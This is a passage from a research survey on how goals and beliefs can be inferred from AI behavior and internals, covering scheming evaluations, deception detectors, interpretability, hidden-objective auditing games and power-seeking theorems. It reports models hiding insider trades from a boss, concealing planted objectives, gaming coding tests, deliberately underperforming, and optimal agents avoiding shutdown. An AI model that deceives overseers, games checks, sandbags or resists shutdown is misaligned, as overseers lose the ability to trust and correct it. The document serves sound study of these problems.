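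The comparison can also mislead if testers design the scenario around only one of the versions being compared. Suppose they include a threat, see no misbehavior, and keep adjusting the wording until some appears. If they then remove the threat, misbehavior will probably decline, because wording that worked by luck with the threat may not work without it. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting their scenarios on randomly chosen combinations of features and models. But they still had to make adjustments to get enough misbehavior to study, so their results may not carry over to ordinary use. Some models also wrote that they might be in a test.

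They acknowledge that they did not manage to write down an explicit account of what the models believed and which outcomes the models were acting toward. Without one, they say, their results do not directly show whether the models were scheming.

### Two unknowns instead of one

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why such an account is hard to write. The three Google DeepMind researchers wanted to test methods for detecting when an AI system is deceiving someone. They needed examples that were clearly deceptive or clearly honest, but to tell which was which, they had to know what the system believed and wanted.

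They apply Dennett's test to beliefs as well as goals. If we know two of three things about a system (its beliefs, its desires and its actions), we can often work out the third. This works fairly well for animals because their desires are familiar. We can be confident that dogs like meat, so a dog that ignores a bowl of it probably hasn't noticed it. Nobody has an equally reliable list of desires for language models. Saying that a model wants to reduce its training loss is no more helpful than saying that animals want to spread their genes, since it describes what shaped the system rather than what the system is thinking about.

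The beliefs are also harder to establish, because a prompt can change them or lead the model to pretend. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept saying that it was Qwen and was hard to talk out of it, but this did not happen when it was told to *pretend* to be Qwen. The researchers conclude that the first prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it was mistaken and not lying.

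One scenario in a popular honesty test gives a Secret Service agent a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini replied as the agent and described its own ramrod posture, which suggests it was writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues told it to stop playing a role, it almost always went back to answering as Gemini. The two kinds of prompt were worded similarly, but they seem to have differed in how they affected what the model treated as true.

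Another difficulty is that a chatbot's actions are all utterances. If a man says the ice is safe but walks around the lake, his route is better evidence of what he believes than his words. If a chatbot contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement to trust. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that carry out tasks with tools, because what they do can conflict with what they say. But such tasks are more complex, so the models' behavior has more possible explanations.

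Changing the situation slightly can sometimes show whether a behavior is a plan or a habit. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it still whines when the owner is obviously skeptical, it has probably learned a habit. Researchers can run the same kind of test on a language model by changing what the other person in the conversation knows.

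Smith and colleagues do not expect such experiments to determine beliefs and goals uniquely. If a woman says that she left her keycard at home, there may be no precise fact about whether she believes it is on the bed, in her coat, or just somewhere in the house. They argue that beliefs can still be useful for prediction.

### Whether the goal came with the prompt

A model may pursue a goal only because someone assigned it, as when Everitt and colleagues asked models to build towers of blocks. Assigning a goal is harmless in a test of effort but misleading in a test of what the model wants. Shkolnikov (2026) argues in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that research on deception often confuses the two.

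Shkolnikov's main example is a simulation by Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4 played an investment manager, received an insider tip, traded on it and hid this from its boss. Nobody told it to lie, but the prompt supplied the role, the pressure to make money and the tip, and changes to the instructions strongly affected how often the model made the trade. He compares such a model to a person reading out a misleading script, who may deceive the listener but is following the script's plan.

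He describes three other mistakes that can occur before the question of where a goal came from arises. One is to assume that a model made a decision earlier because it reports one later. Suppose a model says it has secretly chosen a number, and several turns later a user asks what it is. If researchers remove all randomness up to that question, every copy of the model is in the same state when the user asks. If the copies then give different numbers, they cannot be reporting different choices made earlier.

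Another mistake is to treat every false answer as one the model preferred. Models usually pick their words at random from a distribution, so a model that strongly favors the truth will occasionally say something false. Shkolnikov therefore looks at which answer the model gives the highest probability. This test is too crude on its own, because it would count a model that gives the truth 60 percent and a lie 40 percent as preferring the truth. If the model's probability of lying rose from 1 to 40 percent whenever lying was advantageous, that would be good evidence that the advantage mattered. The methods for noisily rational agents use this kind of information.

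The remaining mistake is to assume that a model favors a falsehood because of what it can gain. Shkolnikov suggests comparing two lies in the trading example. Denying a trade that took place protects the profit, while admitting to a trade that never happened gains nothing. If the model favors only the first lie, the reason may be the advantage, or the model could have learned from human writing that people rarely confess to things they haven't done. A better test is to change what the boss knows, as in the test with the skeptical dog owner. In experiments on two families of open models, Shkolnikov reports that some deceptive-looking behavior appeared without any such mechanism, but that changing what the recipient knew could also affect how much a model favored deception.

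He adds that even this would not show that the goal was the model's own, because the model may have learned the strategy from its training data. This standard is too strict if it requires a goal to come from neither the prompt nor training, since a model has few other sources of goals. People get many of their goals from their upbringing, and we still call those goals theirs. For a developer, the more useful distinction is between a goal that disappears when the prompt changes and one that the model has in every conversation. Editing the prompt can remove the first kind, but removing the second would probably require further training.

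## Does looking inside the model settle what its goal is?

Two models can behave identically and still arrive at their answers in different ways. Developers can read every number that a model computes on the way to an answer, and they can change those numbers and watch what happens, which gives them evidence that no record of behavior contains. To identify the model's goal from this evidence, they have to work out what mechanism the numbers belong to and then decide which part of it is the goal.

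### What the mechanism adds

Three simple programs can stand in for the hotel guest, and because all three always order coffee, someone who only watched breakfast couldn't tell them apart. The first, the table, stores one instruction, "at breakfast, order coffee". The second, the scorer, stores 1 for coffee and 0 for tea, and orders the drink with the higher number. The third, the miser, stores 0 for coffee and 1 for tea, and orders the drink with the lower number.

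Someone who can edit the programs can tell the scorer from the table. Swapping the scorer's two numbers makes it order tea, but the table has no such numbers. The waiter could not run this experiment on his guest. The swap shows what the same planner does with a different reward function, and it counts against the indifferent explanation, in which the reward function doesn't affect the choice.

The miser is harder to interpret. It may like tea and pick what it likes less. Or its numbers may measure how bad each option is, like the distances in a route planner that picks the shortest route. We know everything about how the miser works, but we still have to decide whether a high number means good or bad. In a larger program, the other parts might help us decide, for instance if the program learns to avoid whatever raised the number in the past. But treating avoidance as a sign of dislike is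 a normative assumption.

A trained network also has far more parts than these programs, and its parts are unlabeled. Even with a complete account of how the CoinRun agent works, someone would still have to decide whether its goal was to go right, as its moves suggested, or to reach the wall, as its reward estimates suggested.

### Many mechanisms in one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether researchers' usual standards identify a single mechanism. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every part of it. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

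One common strategy is to find a circuit, a part of the network that can perform the task alone, and then work out what each of its neurons computes. Méloux and colleagues ran each candidate circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. The neurons of each circuit could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, for a total of 45,543 readings.

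The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its steps. To test a match, researchers run the network on one input, overwrite the chosen neurons with their values from a run on another input, and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 matches that passed every such test, including some for each algorithm.

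These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Two explanations count as conflicting even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons. A circuit that still works when the rest of the network is removed may also be one that the intact network hardly uses. The perfect matches for both algorithms are harder to dismiss, because the two algorithms are conflicting accounts of what the network computes.

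The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates. This is mildly encouraging, since language models do many things at once. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

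Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can decide between explanations, and ask why an entirely different explanation should be rejected because it involves one more neuron. They also consider the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict and control the network. This would satisfy a developer who wants to know when a model will leak data, but it is less satisfying if the explanations imply different goals.

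Méloux and colleagues' counts also leave out the ambiguity that would matter most to the waiter. When they read neurons as logic gates, they treated two readings as the same if they differed only by swapping 0 and 1. That makes sense for logic gates, but if the number stood for how much a guest likes coffee, the swap would turn a coffee lover into a contrarian.

### When any algorithm fits any network

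Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. To say that a network carries out an algorithm, researchers need an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. They usually allow only linear maps, which mix activations in fixed proportions. Sutter and colleagues allowed any reversible map and made five assumptions:

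- the possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as texts do
- any two inputs produce different activations in every layer
- in every layer, some activations lead to each possible output
- the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order
- the network solves the task, as the algorithm does

Some map therefore makes the algorithm pass every overwriting test in which the new values come from other inputs. Each input produces distinct activations, so the map can assign them whatever intermediate value the algorithm requires for that input. When a researcher changes that value, the map can translate the change into activations that produce the output the algorithm would give after the same change.

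Such maps can be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained neural networks to serve as maps for Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The two smallest models never learned to do this. The algorithm being tested first works out the order of the names and then picks the person who isn't giving the mango away. With a flexible map, this algorithm matched the models perfectly even before training, when their weights were random.

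A random network has no method for finding Juana, so the map must have supplied one. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that weren't in the map's training data, it did badly. Linear maps gave more sensible results. For the largest model, they came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and their success over time roughly followed the model's own. The researchers say this inclines them toward linear maps, but they can't formally justify that preference.

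### Where the comparison with planners holds and where it fails

The alignment map in Sutter and colleagues' theorem connects an algorithm to a network, just as the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem connects a reward function to a policy. If we allow any planner, it can store the policy itself, so every reward function fits. Likewise, if we allow any map, it can store enough of the computation to make every algorithm fit. Researchers therefore assume that planners are nearly rational or that maps are linear, though the data don't require either assumption.

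The comparison fails on simplicity. A degenerate planner-reward pair can be about as short as the right one, but the maps that make a wrong algorithm fit seem to be very complicated. These maps also tend to fail on new cases when researchers have to learn them from limited data, as happened with the unfamiliar names. By contrast, a degenerate pair that fits the whole policy never makes a wrong prediction.

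Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) rely on this difference when they reply to the theorem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They compare the theorem to an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that claims about what a physical object computes become trivial if its states can be matched to a program's states in any way at all. Geiger and colleagues accept that every network then implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, but they argue that a good explanation must also predict what the system will do in unobserved cases.

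Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who sees two pairs of pictures and says whether both pairs show the same relation, such as "matching". If she judges each pair separately and then compares the two judgments, she should also succeed when one pair consists of arrows. An explanation that works only for the original pictures does not capture her method. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate such steps inside language models and could then predict how the models would handle altered versions of a task.

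This is a good answer to the extrapolation problem, in which developers want to know what a model will do next. It doesn't help with the interpretation problem. One algorithm could score drinks by how much the guest likes them and pick the highest, while another scores them by how much she dislikes them and picks the lowest. Multiplying by −1 converts one set of scores into the other, and this is a linear map, so both algorithms fit the same activations through equally simple maps. They also predict the same choice for every new breakfast and after every change a researcher makes to the activations.

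### A map of the goal inside a language model

Arghal and colleagues could locate the goal square from GPT-OSS-20B's activations, and they also tried to read the rest of the grid. On 11-by-11 grids, a flexible probe (a small neural network) correctly identified 76 percent of the squares, while a linear probe identified 39 percent. Sutter and colleagues' results give reason for caution about the higher figure, since a flexible probe may compute part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations.

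The researchers then compared the model's moves with the decoded map. On average, 83 percent of the moves were the best available on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58 percent were correct on the decoded one. The model may therefore have been heading for the goal while mistaken about its location. But with only four directions to choose from, a wrong move will often be right on a slightly different grid, so it would help to know how many of these mistakes would be correct on randomly distorted maps. The moves also matched the real grid more often than the decoded map, at 87 percent.

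When Arghal and colleagues allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps did better than the real grid. They take this as a sign that the model is uncertain where things are, but each additional candidate also gives a move another chance to count as correct.

A more direct test is to change the map inside the model and see whether it goes somewhere else. The researchers replaced activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. This affected the model's moves only when they changed all layers at once, either at the positions where the model processes the grid or just before it answers. Changing all layers at the grid positions is much like giving the model a different grid. Changing one layer at the kind of position from which the probes had decoded the map had no effect. So a probe can find the goal's location in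 activations that, as far as this preliminary test shows, don't affect the model's moves.

The behavioral tests also revealed that the model was attracted to keys. In some grids, it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it always picked up the key. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. A probe for the goal square would not have revealed the attraction, because a probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and it can miss even that, as Rajcic and Søgaard's probes did.

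### Searching for something that someone has hidden

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams have to discover it without knowing what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have the objective of reward hacking, which means earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal it. Three of the four teams found the objective. In another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, the models' inputs and outputs alone were not enough to identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

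People can't play the same game twice because they know the answer afterward. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviors in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a secret wish for users to become emotionally attached. They planted each behavior with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess, which gave 56 models.

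The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any guess was right. The best tools used another AI model to produce many varied prompts. Some prompts had the investigated model continue a plain document, some had it write the user's next message, and some supplied the first words of its answer.

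| Tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Many documents to continue | 58.0% |
| Many messages written as the user | 53.2% |
| Many answers with the first words supplied | 51.6% |
| Records of conversations designed to reveal misconduct | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that used the model's internals never matched the best prompting tools. They raised the investigator's average success rate from 40 to 47 percent on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than without them.

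Internal tools did help in some cases. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator discovered this in 1 run out of 16. It succeeded in 8 runs when it could see features, which are patterns in the model's activations that often correspond to a recognizable topic. The features concerned regulation and criticism of government, so the investigator knew what to ask about. It did even better when it could supply the first words of the model's answers, succeeding in 15 runs.

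In other cases the tool produced the right evidence, but the investigator drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. Its features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never discovered the cheating. The tool for making models more honest often led them to admit to faults they did not have. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators to use such tools better, so the low scores may be partly due to using a small model as the investigator.

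A successful run also need not identify the model's goal, because the investigator had to describe what the model does, and for most of the 14 behaviors that description mentions no goal. An investigator that reported that a model steers conversations toward emotional connection would have found the planted behavior whether the model had emotional attachment as a goal or had only learned a way of speaking. This is progress on extrapolation, since the auditors learned how the model behaves in situations they might not have thought to try, but the experiment did not test whether they could tell one explanation of that behavior from another.

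### What planted goals can show about goals that arise in training

Because researchers know what they planted, they can learn which tools are useless even in favorable conditions and how results depend on how a model was trained. In AuditBench, the average success rate was 51 percent for the easiest group of models and 22 percent for the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviors. A method tested on only one kind of planted goal could therefore look much better than it is.

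But planting a goal in a model through training leaves traces in its activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 specially trained models with their versions from before that training. They fed both versions random web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens (words or parts of words). Although the text was unrelated to the training, the difference often revealed what the training was about. It translated into words such as "culinary" for a model trained on false claims about baking, and into "cat" and "kitty" for a model that had come to love cats after training only on lists of numbers.

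An AI investigator with this information identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat, and specific details over 30 times as well. Minder and colleagues suspect that the models had overfitted to training data on a single subject. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the traces, though in some cases the model then learned the planted material less well. A goal that developed gradually during broad training might leave no such traces, so tools that can read planted goals from activations would probably work less well on an ordinary model.

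The prompting tools have a similar advantage. Asking a model to continue a text worked best on models that had learned from documents, where it succeeded in up to 87 percent of runs, probably because the task resembled their training. Another model, which gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, had learned from conversations with users who said they worked there. When it had to write the user's messages, it invented similar users, so the investigator was partly recovering the training data.

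Planted goals may also depend on the prompt differently than natural ones do. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, and reminded it of this role in the instructions for every audit. A goal planted this way might belong to the character rather than the model. On the other hand, training these models not to confess may have made them harder to audit than a model whose goal arose without anyone trying to hide it.

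When a goal arises without anyone deliberately training it into a model, there is no record of the goal to compare with an auditor's conclusion. If an auditor concludes that such a model wants its users to become attached to it, developers can check whether the model encourages attachment in new situations, and whether it stops when they alter the activations that the auditor identified as the cause. If both checks succeed, developers could predict the behavior and perhaps remove it. They would still have to decide whether to call those activations a desire for attachment, a fear of being left alone, or a habit picked up from human conversation.

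## Are the negative results the main predictive work that formal definitions have done?

A formal definition of a goal can be useful without predicting anything. It may simply show two researchers that they mean different things by the word. It does predictive work only if it leads to a claim that could turn out to be right or wrong. Three questions help to judge whether this has happened:

- Could someone check the claim, and does it go beyond what the definition already contained?
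- Was the claim new, or had informal reasoning already led people to it?
- Did it change what researchers did, or what they expected to find?

In a sense, no proof goes beyond its premises, so what matters is how hard the conclusion was to see from them. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that every reward function fits every policy is easy to see once we allow planners that ignore the reward function. It is much harder to guess from the definition of a Markov decision process that the sitter and the climber, who have opposite feelings about the stairs, will always behave alike.

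### Warnings before the experiment

The best argument for the negative results is that they can show, before anyone spends money on a method, that it cannot be relied on and what assumption it lacks.

Suppose a company wants to film people all day and train a large neural network to infer both what they want and what mistakes they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann's results imply that the company would still need an assumption about people's rationality, however much footage it collected. Shah and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this. The network that predicted behavior best recovered almost useless rewards, so a company choosing by predictive accuracy would have ended up with the worst network for inferring what people want.

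Sutter and colleagues' theorem about alignment maps led to a more surprising prediction, that a flexible map could match an algorithm to a language model with random weights. Their experiments confirmed it, which gives researchers who study models' internals a reason to test their maps on new cases.

The negative results also help find assumptions in proposals that seem to make none. Some psychologists explain human biases as the best use of limited thinking time. One could go further and treat the biases as optimal for our ancestors' environments, which would supply a model of how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false. An observer who accepted the proposal would conclude that someone who uses contraception is making a mistake.

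An impossibility theorem shows only that a method has no guarantee of working, and the method may still work without one. Shah and colleagues' network could have found good rewards by luck, or because such networks happen to be biased toward them, and the theorem does not give the odds. Companies train language models on people's comparisons using a formula that treats human errors as random, although psychologists know that many are systematic. The resulting models are still useful enough to sell. This does not contradict the theorems, which concern what could go wrong in some case that the data allow.

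Some negative results, such as Santos-Grueiro's theorem about testing, also add little to their premises. His bound adds more, because it gives a numerical limit on how far a model's behavior can differ when the model recognizes a test.

### Older versions of the same point

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of David Hume's eighteenth-century argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. They treat behavior as what is and the reward function as what ought to be. The comparison is a little loose, because whether a guest likes coffee seems to be a fact about her. Two twentieth-century philosophers made arguments closer to the theorem.

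In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist can translate the word as "rabbit" or as "part of a rabbit" if he adjusts his translations of other words, such as the word for "same". Quine argued that two complete translation manuals could conflict and still fit everything the speakers are disposed to say. More data about behavior would not help the linguist choose between them, just as it would not help Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who already knows the whole policy.

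Donald Davidson applied similar reasoning to minds in essays from the 1970s. People's actions depend on both their beliefs and their desires, so an interpreter who revises his view of someone's beliefs can usually still explain her behavior by revising his view of her desires. Davidson's remedy was a principle of charity, the normative assumption that other people are mostly reasonable and mostly right about the world.

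The formal version is narrower than this work but easier to settle. Philosophers still dispute Quine's thesis, partly because nobody has written two complete rival manuals for a real language. Anyone can write the indifferent planner in one line and check that it fits the behavior. Still, a reader of Quine and Davidson would not have been surprised that behavior fits many goals.

The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin had already made the same point with a different argument. In papers from 2007 and 2008, they argued that choices alone don't reveal what makes people better off, because an economist must first assume something about how people's choices relate to their preferences. With such an assumption, choices can reveal mistakes as well as preferences. Suppose someone pays extra to bet on heads after a run of tails. If we assume that she cares about the money and not about which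 side lands up, her bets show that she wrongly believes heads is more likely than tails.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to judge welfare without dividing choices into preferences and mistakes. Under their rule, coffee is better for a guest than tea if she never chooses tea when coffee is also on offer. If she takes whichever pot is nearer, the rule ranks neither drink above the other. An economist can rank the drinks by discarding some of her choices, such as those she made without noticing the second pot. But this requires evidence that she hadn't noticed it, which her choices don't provide.

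So about a decade before Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, some economists knew that judgments about welfare need assumptions from outside the choice data, and had begun to work out which ones. The formal treatment in machine learning extended the problem to complete policies in changing environments. It also added a measure of the possible harm, a theorem that the worst-case regret is at least half the maximum.

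### Any behavior maximizes something

Rohin Shah made the best-known argument of this kind in writing on AI safety in 2018, in reply to a line of thought about how very capable agents must behave. If a guest will pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa, and a third to swap cocoa for tea, she ends up with the drink she started with and three pennies fewer. A capable agent would presumably avoid such losses. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function. Some readers concluded that advanced AI would relentlessly pursue a goal.

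Shah replied that any behavior maximizes some utility function. We can give a value of 1 to whatever the agent does next, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to anything else. A robot that only twitches maximizes such a function, yet nobody would say it is pursuing a goal. The construction is essentially the same as Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy explanation, and others had used it before Shah.

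It was therefore not new, and it needs hardly any mathematics, but it changed what people argued. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but replies that it misses a connection between consistency and goals, which depends on whether a utility function is the best and simplest explanation of the behavior. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah, but claims only that there is a tendency toward goal-directedness, not that consistency guarantees it.

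Shah's argument leaves open whether advanced AI will pursue goals. People may build systems that pursue goals because such systems are useful, or training may reward systems for what they achieve. But the argument does mean that anyone who expects dangerous goals needs a reason of this sort, because consistency alone isn't one. MacDermott and colleagues exclude utility functions over the agent's own actions from their measure of goal-directedness to deal with the same problem.

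The natural reply in all these debates is that we should choose the simplest explanation. Quine accepted that linguists would prefer simple manuals, but denied that their preference tracked any fact about the speakers. Armstrong and Mindermann went further and argued that the explanation we want may not even be the simplest by a standard measure. Their argument is the best candidate for something formalization added to the older ones, and one of their NeurIPS reviewers also considered it the novel part. Without a measure of length in bits, it would be hard to say how much complexity someone adds by reversing the signs of both planner and reward.

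The claim is the most original of the negative results about goals, and it influenced later work, such as Shah and colleagues' search for weak assumptions about planners. But it is also among the hardest to test, because it depends on an uncomputable measure and an unspecified constant, and its stronger form is still a conjecture.

### Finding beliefs when the goal is known

If beliefs and desires trade off against each other in explaining behavior, then fixing the desires should reveal the beliefs. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a result of this kind in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. The observer knows the agent's utility function and sees what it decides after many changes to its environment. The agent is told about each change but gets no chance to practice. If it always makes the best decision, its decisions determine a causal model of everything in the environment that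 affects its utility. Such a model specifies which things influence which, and how strongly.

Suppose a guest decides every morning whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it is worth 0 to her whatever happens. Leaving it behind is worth 1 if the day is dry and −1 if it is wet, so she should carry it if the chance of a wet day is above one half. The hotel manager announces that he will turn on the garden sprinklers with probability q and otherwise leave things to the weather. If the chance of rain is r, the chance of getting wet is q + (1 − q)r. The manager raises q until she starts to carry the umbrella. If this happens at q = 0.375, then

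0.375 + 0.625r = 0.5, so r = 0.2

The observer can work out the chance of rain from her choices and her known values, without asking her about it. This reverses Amin and Singh's procedure, which used gambles with known odds to find out how much an agent values things.

The manager can also learn about causes from the guest's decisions. He moves the needle of the lobby barometer by hand, tells her that he has done so, and repeats the experiment. If she decides well, she still switches at 0.375, because moving the needle doesn't bring rain. If he could change the wind, her switching point would move. He can therefore learn from her decisions whether rain influences the barometer or the reverse, which he couldn't learn from even a perfect record of rain and barometer readings.

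The general proof works the same way. It finds the mixtures of changes at which the best decision switches, and each switch gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. Richens and Everitt show that this works for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced environments, such as one where some factor changes the spread of the agent's utility but never its average, and so never affects a decision.

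The method also works approximately for imperfect agents. If the guest sometimes accepts an option up to 0.1 worse than the best one, she may switch anywhere between q = 0.31 and q = 0.44, and the manager's estimate of the chance of rain may be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.27. Richens and Everitt prove that when the regret is small, the possible error grows in proportion to it. They also tested the method on simulated decisions in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables.

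The goal has to be fixed because the same behavior can fit different combinations of goal and belief. Suppose getting wet lowers the guest's utility by only 0.6. She should then carry the umbrella if the chance of getting wet is above 0.625, and if she switches at q = 0.375, she must believe the chance of rain is 0.4. A guest who expects rain half as often but minds getting wet more would behave the same way. The manager could tell the two apart by replacing the weather entirely with sprinklers of known odds, as long as he assumed that each guest chooses what she likes best.

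### Getting a map of the world out of a competent agent

Richens and Everitt's theorem covers a single decision that doesn't affect the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that act over many steps and can follow many different instructions. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, each of which the agent can reach from any other, and that for every goal of at most n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer who has such an agent's policy can calculate the probability of every transition in the environment.

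The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot can order the chef's surprise, and we want to know how often it is porridge. We instruct the robot to press one of two buttons and then order the surprise 100 times. The left button succeeds if at most k of the surprises are porridge, and the right button succeeds if more than k are. A competent robot presses the button that is more likely to succeed. If the chance of porridge is 0.3, it presses the right button for every k up to 29 and the left button from 30 on, so the value of k at which it switches reveals the probability.

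With imperfect agents the estimate is less exact, but Richens and colleagues prove that for a transition of probability P the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3 and n = 100, the error limit is 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that succeeds only half as often as it could. At 10,000 steps, the limit for the perfect agent falls to 0.0065. For a rare event, the limit can be larger than the event's probability. If something happens once in 1,000 tries and n is 100, the limit is more than four times the true probability. So an agent can be competent in this sense and still know almost nothing about rare disasters.

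The theorem does not extend to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind has a policy that places no useful limit on the probabilities. A single choice shows at most which action is more likely to work. If a robot that wants porridge chooses one kitchen over another, its chances of getting porridge in the two kitchens may be 2 percent and 1 percent, or 99 and 98.

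They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, and the error fell roughly as the theorem suggests when agents could handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, and shows that it also holds for less general agents.

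Informal reasoning had already led people to opposite views on whether intelligent behavior needs a model of the world. Since 1970, people have cited a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby as proof that every good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates, but Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem establishes much less. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behavior needs no model because the world is its own best model. The new theorems show under what conditions one of these views is right.

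Together, the two theorems also imply that an agent needs to know strictly more to cope with changes in its environment than to achieve new goals in the same environment. For example, a hotel guest who treats a falling barometer as if it caused rain can do well at any task in the hotel unless somebody moves the needle. This implication is not obvious, and one could test it on trained models.

The theorems establish less than the phrase "contain world models" may suggest. Richens and colleagues show that the agent's policy determines the transition probabilities, but they say this doesn't prove that the agent uses them to plan. Their method also recovers the real environment's transition probabilities rather than the agent's beliefs about them. If the agent instead acts competently by the standards of its own beliefs, the same method recovers those beliefs.

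The theorem of Richens and colleagues can apply even to a contrarian agent. A robot that wanted to fail at every instruction, but always did the opposite of what it wanted, would succeed at every instruction and so satisfy the theorem's assumption. Richens and colleagues avoid the problem of unknown rationality because they assume only that the agent achieves the goals it is given, whatever it may want. They can therefore recover a good deal from its behavior, but not what it wants.

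### Counting the goals that favor power

One can ask what most goals would lead an agent to do, instead of trying to identify its particular goal. Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell suggested informally that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the first formal theory of this idea.

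Suppose a guest has to choose between two doors. One leads to a room with only cocoa, and the other to a buffet with coffee, tea and juice. She must then choose one drink permanently. Her favorite is at the buffet in 18 of the 24 possible rankings of the four drinks, so she should choose the buffet for three quarters of them.

Being switched off corresponds to the cocoa room, and the states an agent could end up in if it stays on correspond to the buffet. By the same count, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid being switched off. The argument depends on a symmetry in the environment, not on a survival instinct. One choice leads to a copy of everything the other offers, and more. Turner and colleagues prove that where such symmetries exist, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. If the agent maximizes its average reward over time, so is moving toward larger sets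 of final states.

As with MEG, the result depends on which goals are allowed. If the guest can also care about how often she stirs her cocoa and in which direction, the cocoa room may offer as many different futures as the buffet, and the buffet's advantage can disappear. Shah's twitching robot is an extreme case, since its utility function depends on every movement it makes. The theorem therefore has to assume that rewards depend on states of the world, much as arguments from consistency have to assume that the agent cares about outcomes.

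The theorem made an informal idea precise and showed when that idea fails, which is useful to both sides of the dispute. It is much less clear that the theorem predicted anything about trained systems. Developers do not choose reward functions at random, and training rarely produces a perfect policy. The CoinRun agents learned to go right because of where the coin was during training, and counting all possible goals would not have shown that. Applying such a count to a trained model would require knowing how often training produces each goal, which is hard to learn from behavior.

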